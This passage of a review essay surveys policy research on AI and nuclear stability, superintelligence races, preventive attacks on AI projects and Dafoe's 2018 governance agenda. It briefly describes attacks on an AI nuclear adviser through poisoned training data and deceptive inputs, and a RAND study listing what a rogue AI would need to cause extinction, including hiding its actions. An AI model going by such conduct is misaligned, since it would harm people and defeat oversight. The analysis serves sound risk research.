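| Alarmists | Even a system that barely works would frighten rivals, and it could fail in use | It will in the end, and will probably destroy humanity |
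| Subversionists | Enemies could trick it, which might help or harm stability | Nobody could trick it or control it |

Complacents tended to think about technology more than strategy. They argued that a computer able to outperform humans at judging whether to escalate a nuclear crisis would have to outperform them at everything. Some people with the opposite view had worked on earlier algorithms for military decisions and remembered how badly those had performed. Subversionists could end up on either side. A state confident that it could fool its enemy's tracking system would worry less about its own missiles, but one that thought it could fool an enemy's warning system might risk a first strike.

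Even if the Complacents are right about the technology, the Alarmists could be right about the danger, because a frightened government may react to a system that does not work.

### Finding mobile missile launchers

A mobile launcher is hard to destroy because it can move while the weapon is on its way. Suppose that an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is at the moment of firing, and that the launcher then drives off at 30 kilometres an hour. After ten minutes it could be anywhere within 5 kilometres, a circle of about 79 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the radius is 10 kilometres and the area about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the flight time multiplies the area by four, because the area grows with the square of the time:

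area = π × (speed × time)²

The speed is only an illustration, and a launcher confined to roads could not reach every point in the circle. But the example shows why better tracking is not enough: an attacker who knows exactly where the launcher started must still cover the whole circle. The attacker can shrink it only by using a faster weapon, firing from closer range, or sending the weapon a new position in flight.

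Geist and Lohn took their warhead counts from an unpublished RAND model. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three W88 warheads, each about thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, to cover one launcher. It would need five of the smaller W76 warheads. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. At a range of only a few minutes' flight, even conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use those is easier to believe.

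By those figures, attacking a hundred launchers on patrol would take 300 W88 or 500 W76 warheads. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly every launcher. If each strike had a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all hundred would be about 0.6 per cent. On average five would survive, each able to fire a nuclear missile.

Those odds should deter an attacker, but they may not reassure the defender, who cannot inspect the attacker's software and must plan for the possibility that it works. The defender might build more warheads or prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack. Russia had once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It seems to have returned to silos, with a new missile called Sarmat, because it feared the mobile ones had become vulnerable. Since a silo is unlikely to survive a first strike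 on its own, Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch early, perhaps in response to a false alarm.

According to Geist and Lohn, a capability that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already works. One reason may be that a state that expects to lose its deterrent soon still has weapons and a motive to use them quickly. The attacker would also have to act quickly, because each chance to strike would last only minutes.

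*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* suggested a practical remedy, an agreement between states not to place weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Inspectors can check where missiles are, so this would avoid the monitoring problem that Allen and Chan described. Since then governments have moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 the United States accused Russia of cheating and left the treaty that had banned both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

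### An AI that advises leaders

The paper's second case concerns AI that advises people on whether to escalate. Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to give a computer direct control of its launchers, but they expected leaders to consult AI. They thought that by 2040 it might play parts of military war games better than any human. DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, was already working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage supplies and fight battles. In 2019, a year after the paper, DeepMind's program outranked 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

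After a few such victories, commanders would probably come to value the machine's advice as much as a human adviser's, or more. That trust might be unjustified. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so developers have no real examples for training or testing the system. The paper acknowledged that human advisers have the same problem. At the workshops, some people could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a decision about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it, and the split seemed generational.

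A nuclear adviser would also have enemies, unlike route-planning software for cars. They might hack into it or corrupt its training data, perhaps by behaving misleadingly for long enough to set a false precedent. They might also look for inputs that lead it to the wrong conclusion, as researchers did when they got an image classifier to label JASON's panda a gibbon. This last kind of attack does not require access to the system. In Geist and Lohn's example, an enemy finds a pattern of launches and flight paths that the AI classes as safe even though missiles are on their way. An enemy might also attack because it wrongly believes it has found such a pattern.

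When AI is used to track mobile missile launchers, the danger is that a rival will overestimate it. A state may also trust its own AI adviser too much. Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that principle does not cover misplaced trust in an adviser.

A reliable adviser could also make war less likely by reducing human error. In the most optimistic version, a state would share its adviser with its rival, so that the rival knew which actions would bring retaliation. But the rival could then do everything short of those actions, or study the program for ways to trick it. The paper argued that any adviser should be secure enough to withstand such study, since an enemy might steal the program anyway. Workshop participants expected the danger to be greatest soon after AI gained a new capability, before people understood its faults.

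### Control through chip factories

Participants at the San Francisco workshop also discussed whether governments could control AI itself. They doubted that the treaties and norms against nuclear proliferation would work for AI, because the technologies are so different. The remaining options were to control data, skilled people or computing hardware. Several AI researchers thought that the shortage of skilled people was temporary and that better simulations would make data less important. Hardware might then be the main constraint on AI. Few factories made the necessary chips, such as graphics processors, so a control regime might be possible.

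Many others at the workshop were sceptical, as were most participants in Arlington. Some thought controlling AI would require extreme measures, such as interning AI researchers.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls depended on the small number of suppliers, as the researchers in the minority had suggested. But the workshop had been discussing arms control, and these controls were imposed by one country on a rival. Nothing shows that the officials who designed them got the idea from RAND.

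### The period before superintelligence

Measured against the five questions, Geist and Lohn named and defined superintelligence well, describing it as having abilities that humans could neither comprehend nor control. They reported that most AI experts thought it neither imminent nor inevitable. They discussed its consequences in a few sentences and made no recommendations based on it.

The paper's reason for stopping there was that nuclear policy would hardly matter if superintelligence existed. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it said that superintelligence would "either save or destroy humanity". A benevolent one would prevent nuclear war, and a malevolent one would have many ways of killing everybody besides nuclear strikes.

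This covers only the world after superintelligence exists. Nuclear weapons might matter most in the years before, because a state that fears a rival's superintelligence has to act before the rival has it. The more powerful the state expects superintelligence to be, the stronger its motive to act. If superintelligence would settle humanity's fate, that is a reason to worry more about nuclear war in the meantime.

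The paper also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would obey the government that built it. Its definition excludes this by making superintelligence uncontrollable, but Bostrom's 2014 book, which the paper cites, has a chapter on whether the first project to succeed could dominate the world. A rival government might fear conquest even if it thought the machine perfectly safe.

Strategists distinguish a preemptive attack, which answers a blow that seems imminent, from a preventive one, which aims to stop the balance of power from shifting. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive. To attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, a government would have to believe several things at once:

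- The rival is close to superintelligence.
- Superintelligence in the rival's hands, or out of its control, would be disastrous for the attacker.
- Destroying data centres or sabotaging the work would delay the project for long enough to matter.
- The rival's retaliation would be less bad than waiting.

The last is the hardest to believe, but an attacker could start with sabotage or a cyberattack and hope to avoid retaliation altogether. The main danger would then be escalation, which is a problem of crisis stability.

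Geist and Lohn did not consider that an AI laboratory might itself become a target, though they had the ideas they needed to analyse that possibility. They stressed that beliefs about AI can matter as much as what it can do, and they reported the participants' view that new capabilities are riskiest at first. They applied these ideas to AI used to find missiles.

The paper's defenders could say that no government seemed to be near superintelligence in 2017, and that the paper covers much of the period before it. Any AI that threatens nuclear forces but remains fallible belongs to one of the two middle futures. The best defence came later, from the political scientist James Fearon in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Fearon argued that general AI would not give a country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared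 nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. An attacker could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the race to general AI keeps its deterrent and has much less reason to attack first.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argued the opposite, that a large enough lead in AI could endanger deterrence. Even if Fearon is right, frightened leaders may not agree with him. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, pointed out in another chapter of the 2025 collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically infeasible. Geist and Lohn had made the same point about missile launchers.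 They were right to spend most of a short paper on the middle futures, but their reason for leaving out superintelligence was bad.

### Later work on AI and nuclear weapons

Lohn and Geist quickly took their argument to a wider audience. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they wrote that existing AI was far from becoming self-aware and turning on its creators. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a popular account that also told readers not to worry about Hollywood's killer robots. This distance from science fiction probably made it easier for nuclear specialists to take the RAND paper seriously.

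Many of those specialists soon wrote about the same problems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published three volumes on AI and nuclear risk in 2019 and 2020. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke described six ways in which AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* appeared in 2023, and the reviewer in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called it the most important recent book on preventing nuclear war. RAND's paper was among the early works on the subject but not the first. Geist and Lohn cited a 2017 warning by the strategist Paul Bracken, so the growth of the field is weak evidence of their influence.

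Geist's later book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), develops a doubt the paper had mentioned only briefly, about whether AI could ever find all the hidden weapons. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains Geist's two main reasons. The first is that some of the information will be false, because sensors fail and enemies lie. An analyst needs a theory to decide which reports to ignore, and cannot get that theory from the reports themselves.

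The second reason comes from computer science. Each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, but combining its reports with the others takes more computation. In the hardest cases, the computation needed grows faster than anyone can add computers, and an answer that arrives after the launchers have moved is useless. Lin added that this result applies to the worst cases, which a commander may never meet, and that an approximate answer can take far less computation than a perfect one.

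Geist also argued that the defender would take countermeasures. A state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does, so it can test decoys and other tricks against them in advance, and AI would help. Another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), singled out Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines" as one of the most inventive in the book. On the technology, Geist's book supports the Complacents and the Subversionists of the 2018 paper. It answers the Alarmists' point about frightened governments only if those governments read and believe it.

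### RAND returns to superintelligence

RAND began publishing heavily on general AI in 2025, after a change of leadership and new funding. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the first problem was the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gave one country a large advantage. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, business leaders and academics. In 2017 the workshop participants had dismissed malevolent AI as a Hollywood nightmare, but in the simulation described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing the National Security Council had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A central problem was working out who was responsible.

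RAND researchers also examined the "destroy" half of the 2018 argument. Michael Vermeer explained their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be a threat of extinction, and then tried to prove it wrong. They concluded that even an AI that fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. Engineered diseases and very powerful greenhouse gases were more plausible ways to kill everyone. To succeed, an AI would need to:

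- have extinction as its aim
- control the physical systems involved
- persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- keep going after society had collapsed

This undercuts the paper's assumption that nuclear strikes could cause extinction. Preventing nuclear war remains just as important, since a catastrophe that some people survive could still kill billions.

Preventive attack became a prominent issue in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state would not try to dominate others with superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might secretly interfere with the training of a model or physically attack data centres. A few months earlier, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply a greater risk of war between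 the great powers.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for RAND the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither could reliably know when the other had gone too far, so each would grow more suspicious of the other. A country might also reach superintelligence first and then be able to block such an attack.

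AI Frontiers published an answer to the critics pointing out that government agencies already spy on rivals' AI projects and prepare cyberattacks on them. That makes some sabotage likely, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), RAND's most direct study of the question, found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. An attack to preserve a monopoly on general AI seemed more likely than an attack to prevent one. One likely reason is that a state that already has general AI can expect to fight from a stronger position than a state that is falling behind.

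Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quoted RAND's view that an attack would be most likely if leaders expected general AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark noted that this is an awkward problem for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Geist and Lohn faced a smaller version of this problem, since a government that learns its missiles may be vulnerable could put them on a more dangerous alert.

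Root (2026) used game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and reached a gloomier result. If two states make their choices only once, the main equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both states, such as the misuse or spread of AI. This doesn't contradict the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash found, because states can sabotage each other without going to war.

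RAND's researchers now favour remedies that apply the logic of second-strike forces to AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres, and recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

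These measures can conflict, as the three kinds of stability did in RAND's 2018 paper. Dispersed and hidden data centres are harder to destroy, so a rival is less tempted to attack them. But they are also harder to monitor, and a government that can't see what its rival is building may assume the worst.

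## Oxford's AI governance research agenda of 2018

Four months after Geist and Lohn left superintelligence out of their main analysis, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) made it one of the main reasons for building a new field of research. Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. The agenda is a 53-page list of questions with references, most of which Dafoe said readers might want to skim.

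Dafoe wrote the agenda for scholars, policymakers and donors who prioritize extreme stakes. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. He focused on extreme risks partly because they often need early attention and because markets are less likely to address them. He said he did not necessarily think these risks were likely, or more important than others.

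### Three groups of questions

Dafoe divided the field into three parts and compared them to the problems of building a new city.

- **The technical landscape** covers what AI could do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. A city's planners would similarly ask about the price and strength of steel.
- **AI politics** covers what companies, governments and publics want and how they will compete. In the city, these are the developers, businesses and residents.
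- **Ideal governance** covers what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, like the city's master plan. Dafoe called it the least developed part.

The agenda is a security study mainly because of its second part, in which Allan Dafoe called international security potentially the most important subject. He asked what a strategist would ask about a new weapon, such as whether it favours attack over defence, whether moving first brings an advantage, and whether rivals could verify an agreement. He also presented his ideas to security specialists at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The announcement of that talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, contains an early version of the three parts and says that solutions are needed by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

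### A laboratory close to a breakthrough

To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading AI laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could probably develop superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. These might include cyber operations, persuasion, lie detection, military strategy or AI research. The laboratory does not know which ability will come first, how the abilities will combine, or how hard they will be to make safe. It needs advice on what to build, whom to tell and how to release what it builds.

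In this scenario a company has to make the first decisions, whereas Allen and Chan, and Geist and Lohn, had written mostly about governments' choices. Preparing also takes longer than the 6 to 24 months available. Nobody can set up an international inspectorate in that time, so somebody has to plan beforehand.

Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Robust totalitarianism: surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could let a ruler do without the cooperation of soldiers and officials.
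- War between great powers: a state might attack to prevent a shift in power, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
- Superhuman AI whose aims do not fully match human values: this could lead to extinction or another permanent loss.
- Erosion of values through competition: each competitor repeatedly gives up something it cares about in order to keep up with the others.

The second risk includes the preventive attack that Geist and Lohn had left out, though Dafoe cited their paper on the security of nuclear retaliation. The fourth is the least familiar in security writing because it can arise without an accident, attack or villain. For example, a government might let machines make more and more of the decisions it would rather leave to people, because a rival that did so was pulling ahead.

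### Why the agenda is about "transformative AI"

Dafoe defined transformative AI by its effects rather than by how general it is. Other writers had used the term for anything from the reorganisation of an industry to a change as great as the Industrial Revolution, and he chose a level of change between the two.

Dafoe's main reason was uncertainty about which abilities would matter. General AI deserves special attention if its abilities arrive together, transform the world, and arrive before other transformative abilities. He thought the last condition might not hold. Narrow systems for surveillance, hacking or even invention might come much earlier, and a researcher waiting for general AI would miss them.

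The early stages of important technologies are also easy to overlook. The first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people, and it took about ten years after the discovery of penicillin to show convincingly that it was worth a major investment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

Dafoe acknowledged that the broad definition can draw attention away from the largest effects. It also makes the concept hard to test, since almost any important use of AI might radically change somebody's wealth or power. But it suited a field whose researchers did not know how AI would develop. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that AI could not answer simple common-sense questions such as Winograd schemas, in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within about two years, language models were answering most of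 them correctly, long before they could do the full range of human intellectual work.

### The survey behind the 10 and 25 per cent

According to the agenda, AI experts saw about a 10 per cent chance in the next decade, and about a 25 per cent chance in the next two, of AI that could transform the world as much as the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. The figures came from a survey that Dafoe had helped to run, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied.

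The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years (by 2061).

Machines that beat people at everything would surely transform the world, but AI could transform it without going that far. So if the researchers were right about such machines, Dafoe's figures were probably too low for his claim about transformative AI.

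He gave several reasons not to rely on them. The respondents were not experts in forecasting or in the large-scale development of AI. Nobody knew whether they were well calibrated, that is, whether events they called 10 per cent likely happened about one time in ten. But he wrote that more careful approaches pointed to a similar timeline.

The survey contains stronger reasons for doubt. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and the 50 per cent date moved from 45 years away to 122, too large a change for the estimate to be a settled judgment. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass humans at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

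Another of Dafoe's figures is hard to check. He wrote that most respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that superhuman AI would be bad on balance or worse. The published medians were 10 per cent for a bad outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. His figure may be correct in the full data, but adding these two medians does not establish it.

No AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, or even by late 2026. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because an event with a 10 per cent chance usually does not happen. The survey's predictions about particular skills are easier to judge, and they were wrong in both directions. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050, but in 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek outscored the top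 human entrant on the previous year's questions. Respondents expected AI to do publishable mathematics research by itself in about 2059, and by 2026 AI was already proving important theorems. But they expected a robot to fold laundry as quickly as a shop worker by about 2022, which was too early.

Researchers' forecasts changed little until the release of ChatGPT. In a survey of late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. A small group who had also answered the earlier survey had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though this could have been chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the later dates as 2060 in a survey of 2022 and 2047 in a similar one a year later.

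In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave general AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the expert put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039 and 50 per cent by 2050. Multiplying 80 per cent by 25 per cent gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039, compared with Dafoe's figure of 25 per cent by about 2038. The 2026 panel was therefore slightly more cautious than the researchers of 2016, even though its definition of general AI excluded physical work.

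Panels like this one may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts to forecast results on a test of how long a software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, AI can complete with 80 per cent success. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on world politics, had underestimated progress the most. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for a test of extremely hard mathematics was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, although forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Predicting next year's test scores is much easier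 than predicting when general AI will arrive.

Dafoe's argument does not depend on an accurate forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. If there was even a 5 per cent chance of such a large change within ten years, it was reasonable to pay a few dozen people to study it.

### State control and ways to end a race

In 2018 researchers published most basic AI research openly. Dafoe thought this might change if governments came to see AI as a military asset, or if the field came to see it as catastrophically dangerous. He asked when a state would take control of AI companies, what legal powers it could use, and how researchers would respond. He also argued that if close races were the most dangerous, it might be better for the leaders to stop their advances from spreading. Such secrecy could make cooperation harder, because a rival may take it as a sign of hostility.

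Leading companies did become more secretive. In 2023, OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing both competition and safety, so its secrecy was only partly the precaution that Dafoe had in mind.

The agenda listed six conditions that make rivals more likely to cooperate: they see large gains from it, trust each other reasonably well, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, risk little if the other side cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. Dafoe thought AI did badly on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first two, partly because relations between China and the West were good compared with those in earlier arms races. That hope now looks misplaced, and the American chip controls of 2022 further strained those relations.

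He described four kinds of international body, each stronger than the one before:

1. An agency that sets safety standards, so that everybody knows what compliance means.
2. An agency that also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations.
3. An agency able to enforce the rules itself.
4. An authority that develops the most dangerous AI itself and has a monopoly on it.

The last would be AI's equivalent of the American atomic energy plan of 1946. Dafoe called the first "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", the closest he came to a recommendation for governments. In 2024 several countries formed a network of AI safety institutes to share research and testing methods. The network is a weak version of his first agency, since no government has to follow its advice.

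### A model of a race between two teams

For the danger of racing, Dafoe cited a short mathematical model by three colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model uses these quantities:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
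- **Safety level (s)** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.
- **The chance of disaster** is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

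Precautions can change a score by 1 at most, so μ shows how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, the chance that the project succeeds, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same.

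They go on cutting until they reach 0.5. There the gain and the cost are both 0.005, and neither team can do better by changing its own level. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, although both teams would have been better off if they had stayed at 0.8. With n teams, the safety level at this point is:

s = μ / (n × e), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

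The calculation is different when the teams know each other's capabilities. If one team leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other can win by dropping just below 0.2. That gives it almost a 20 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to a defeat it considers as bad as a disaster. To be sure of winning, the leader has to go down to 0.3, because its rival would then have to give up all precautions to catch it. With a larger lead, the leader can choose a higher safety level and still be sure of winning.

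The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, disaster is certain without precautions and impossible with full ones, and nobody knows whether either is true of real AI. The model also allows only one winner. If several companies could profit from similar systems, a small lead would be worth less and they would have less reason to skip precautions.

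The surprising result that ignorance is safest is the least useful today. Armstrong and colleagues argued that real teams in 2013 knew almost nothing about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so the ignorance case no longer describes them. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on the numbers used in the race model.

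The model also treats every precaution as a delay, but in practice some safety work makes a product better. Training language models on human feedback made them more polite and more useful, so companies had good commercial reasons to do it. Dafoe's agenda sorts views of the safety problem by how much safety would cost. If it adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of a system, companies will probably pay for it. If it adds 10 to 100 per cent, much depends on regulation and on whether small accidents give a warning before a large one. If safety costs more than the system itself, a company in a close race is unlikely to pay.

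Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three columns, and so does a higher μ, which makes corner-cutting less rewarding. These more robust results give some support to joint projects and to building trust between countries. Dafoe was less sure that close races are the most dangerous, and cited another economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. He also cited a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned that talk of an AI race could itself do harm.

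### How far Dafoe dealt with superintelligence

On the five questions, Dafoe did better than Allen and Chan or Geist and Lohn. He named superintelligence and defined it clearly. He thought AI would probably become superhuman at most important tasks within the century, and he quoted probabilities for the next two decades. He connected such AI with nuclear war, tyranny, arms control and loss of control.

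However, he traced these consequences mostly by asking questions. He asked whether great powers would ever give up enough authority to an international body, but did not try to answer. His recommendations were also mainly for researchers, so a minister who read the agenda in 2018 would have learned what to worry about but found little to act on.

### The Malicious Use report

Six months before the agenda, the Future of Humanity Institute had co-published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Unlike the agenda, the report covered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included Dafoe, Greg Allen of the Belfer study, Paul Scharre of CNAS and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

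"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covers threats to three kinds of security. In digital security, AI could write convincing fraudulent messages tailored to each of thousands of people at once. In physical security, terrorists could use swarms of small drones. In political security, governments could watch their citizens more closely, and anyone could spread forged video. Brundage and colleagues asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to study and publish.

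The report did not cover accidents, mass unemployment or a "race to the bottom" on safety, though it called the last of these real, important and urgent. Only its conclusion looked further ahead, to very capable systems that need little expertise to use and will accept whatever goals a person gives them. The danger there is still misuse, since such a system does what its user wants.

Legislators took up the report quickly. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed it in a report on AI and recommended that researchers applying for public money be required to show how others might misuse their work. In September Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, the leaders of a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, made malicious use one of four main topics in a white paper on AI. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse in February 2019 when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. Some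 of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, which probably influenced that decision more than the text did.

The agenda seems to have left much less trace in official documents than the Malicious Use report, partly because legislators were not its main audience. The report also suited existing institutions better. Police forces and cybersecurity agencies already deal with fraud and hacking, and a committee can hold a hearing on forged video, but no agency was responsible for dealing with a race to build superintelligence. The report's better fit with the institutions of 2018 does not show that misuse was the greater danger.

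Because the Malicious Use report has a narrow scope, someone who read it alone could conclude that AI is safe as long as criminals and hostile states are kept away from it. The report and the Oxford agenda are more useful when read together. Five years later, in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union named both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control as sources of serious risk from advanced AI.

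### A new field and the end of its institute

In 2018 the field was small. Dafoe said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that almost a dozen people were working at the new centre. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, he listed the agenda first among the centre's main publications and described the field as in its infancy. The agenda gave newcomers a common vocabulary and a reading list. It also gave them a large choice of topics, because Dafoe deliberately did not say which were most important.

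Some of its questions later became lines of research. Dafoe asked how states might close off assets such as computing power, and how outsiders could verify that a developer was complying with an agreement. By 2024 a substantial literature on "compute governance" addressed both questions, and researchers from his centre were among its main authors. In 2023 the centre's Markus Anderljung led a widely read paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, on safety standards and possible licences for the most capable models. The agenda raised its questions four years before the chip controls of 2022, but it did not cause all this work, since the controls would have drawn scholars to computing power anyway.

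The centre left Oxford University in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind. Its former parent, the Future of Humanity Institute, had been in conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, when governments were paying more attention than ever to its main subject.

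In a 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe explained how he thought such research has an effect. In what he called the product model, researchers answer a specific question and a decision-maker uses the answer. In the field-building model, research also produces people who understand the subject, know each other and have enough standing to be heard when important decisions are made. He thought much of the value came from field-building, because nobody could predict which decisions would matter.

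This is a sensible account of a document like the agenda, because a specific plan written in 2018 would have been out of date by the time governments wanted one, but the people who had studied the subject could write another. It is also conveniently very hard to prove wrong, since almost any later job or publication can count as success. Nobody has carried out a fair test, which would compare the advice these people gave with what officials would otherwise have received.

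### Objections to the agenda

Much of the agenda is speculative. Dafoe used "plausible" or "plausibly" more than two dozen times, and many of the dangers he described depend on several uncertain steps. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers, he called it a misunderstanding to think that anyone who studies a risk must believe it probable. A risk is worth studying if attention might reduce it. This justifies some research on unlikely catastrophes, but it does not settle how much, or what other work should give way to it. Scholars who studied facial recognition errors in police work, by contrast, could point to people who had already been harmed.

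The other main objection is that one small community shaped the agenda. Dafoe was open about his intended readers, and many of the people he thanked came from a few institutions with similar concerns and some of the same donors. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, similarly argued that their field as a whole relied on a narrow set of moral assumptions and gave too few outsiders a say in which risks counted.

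The criticism matters most for Dafoe's ideas about power. He put robust totalitarianism first among his four risks, but he also wrote that safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. He recognized the conflict and asked for the least intrusive arrangement that would work, with elections, courts and divided powers as possible safeguards. People who had lived under an intrusive government might have insisted on settling the safeguards first.

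## Two CNAS reports on military accidents and loss of control

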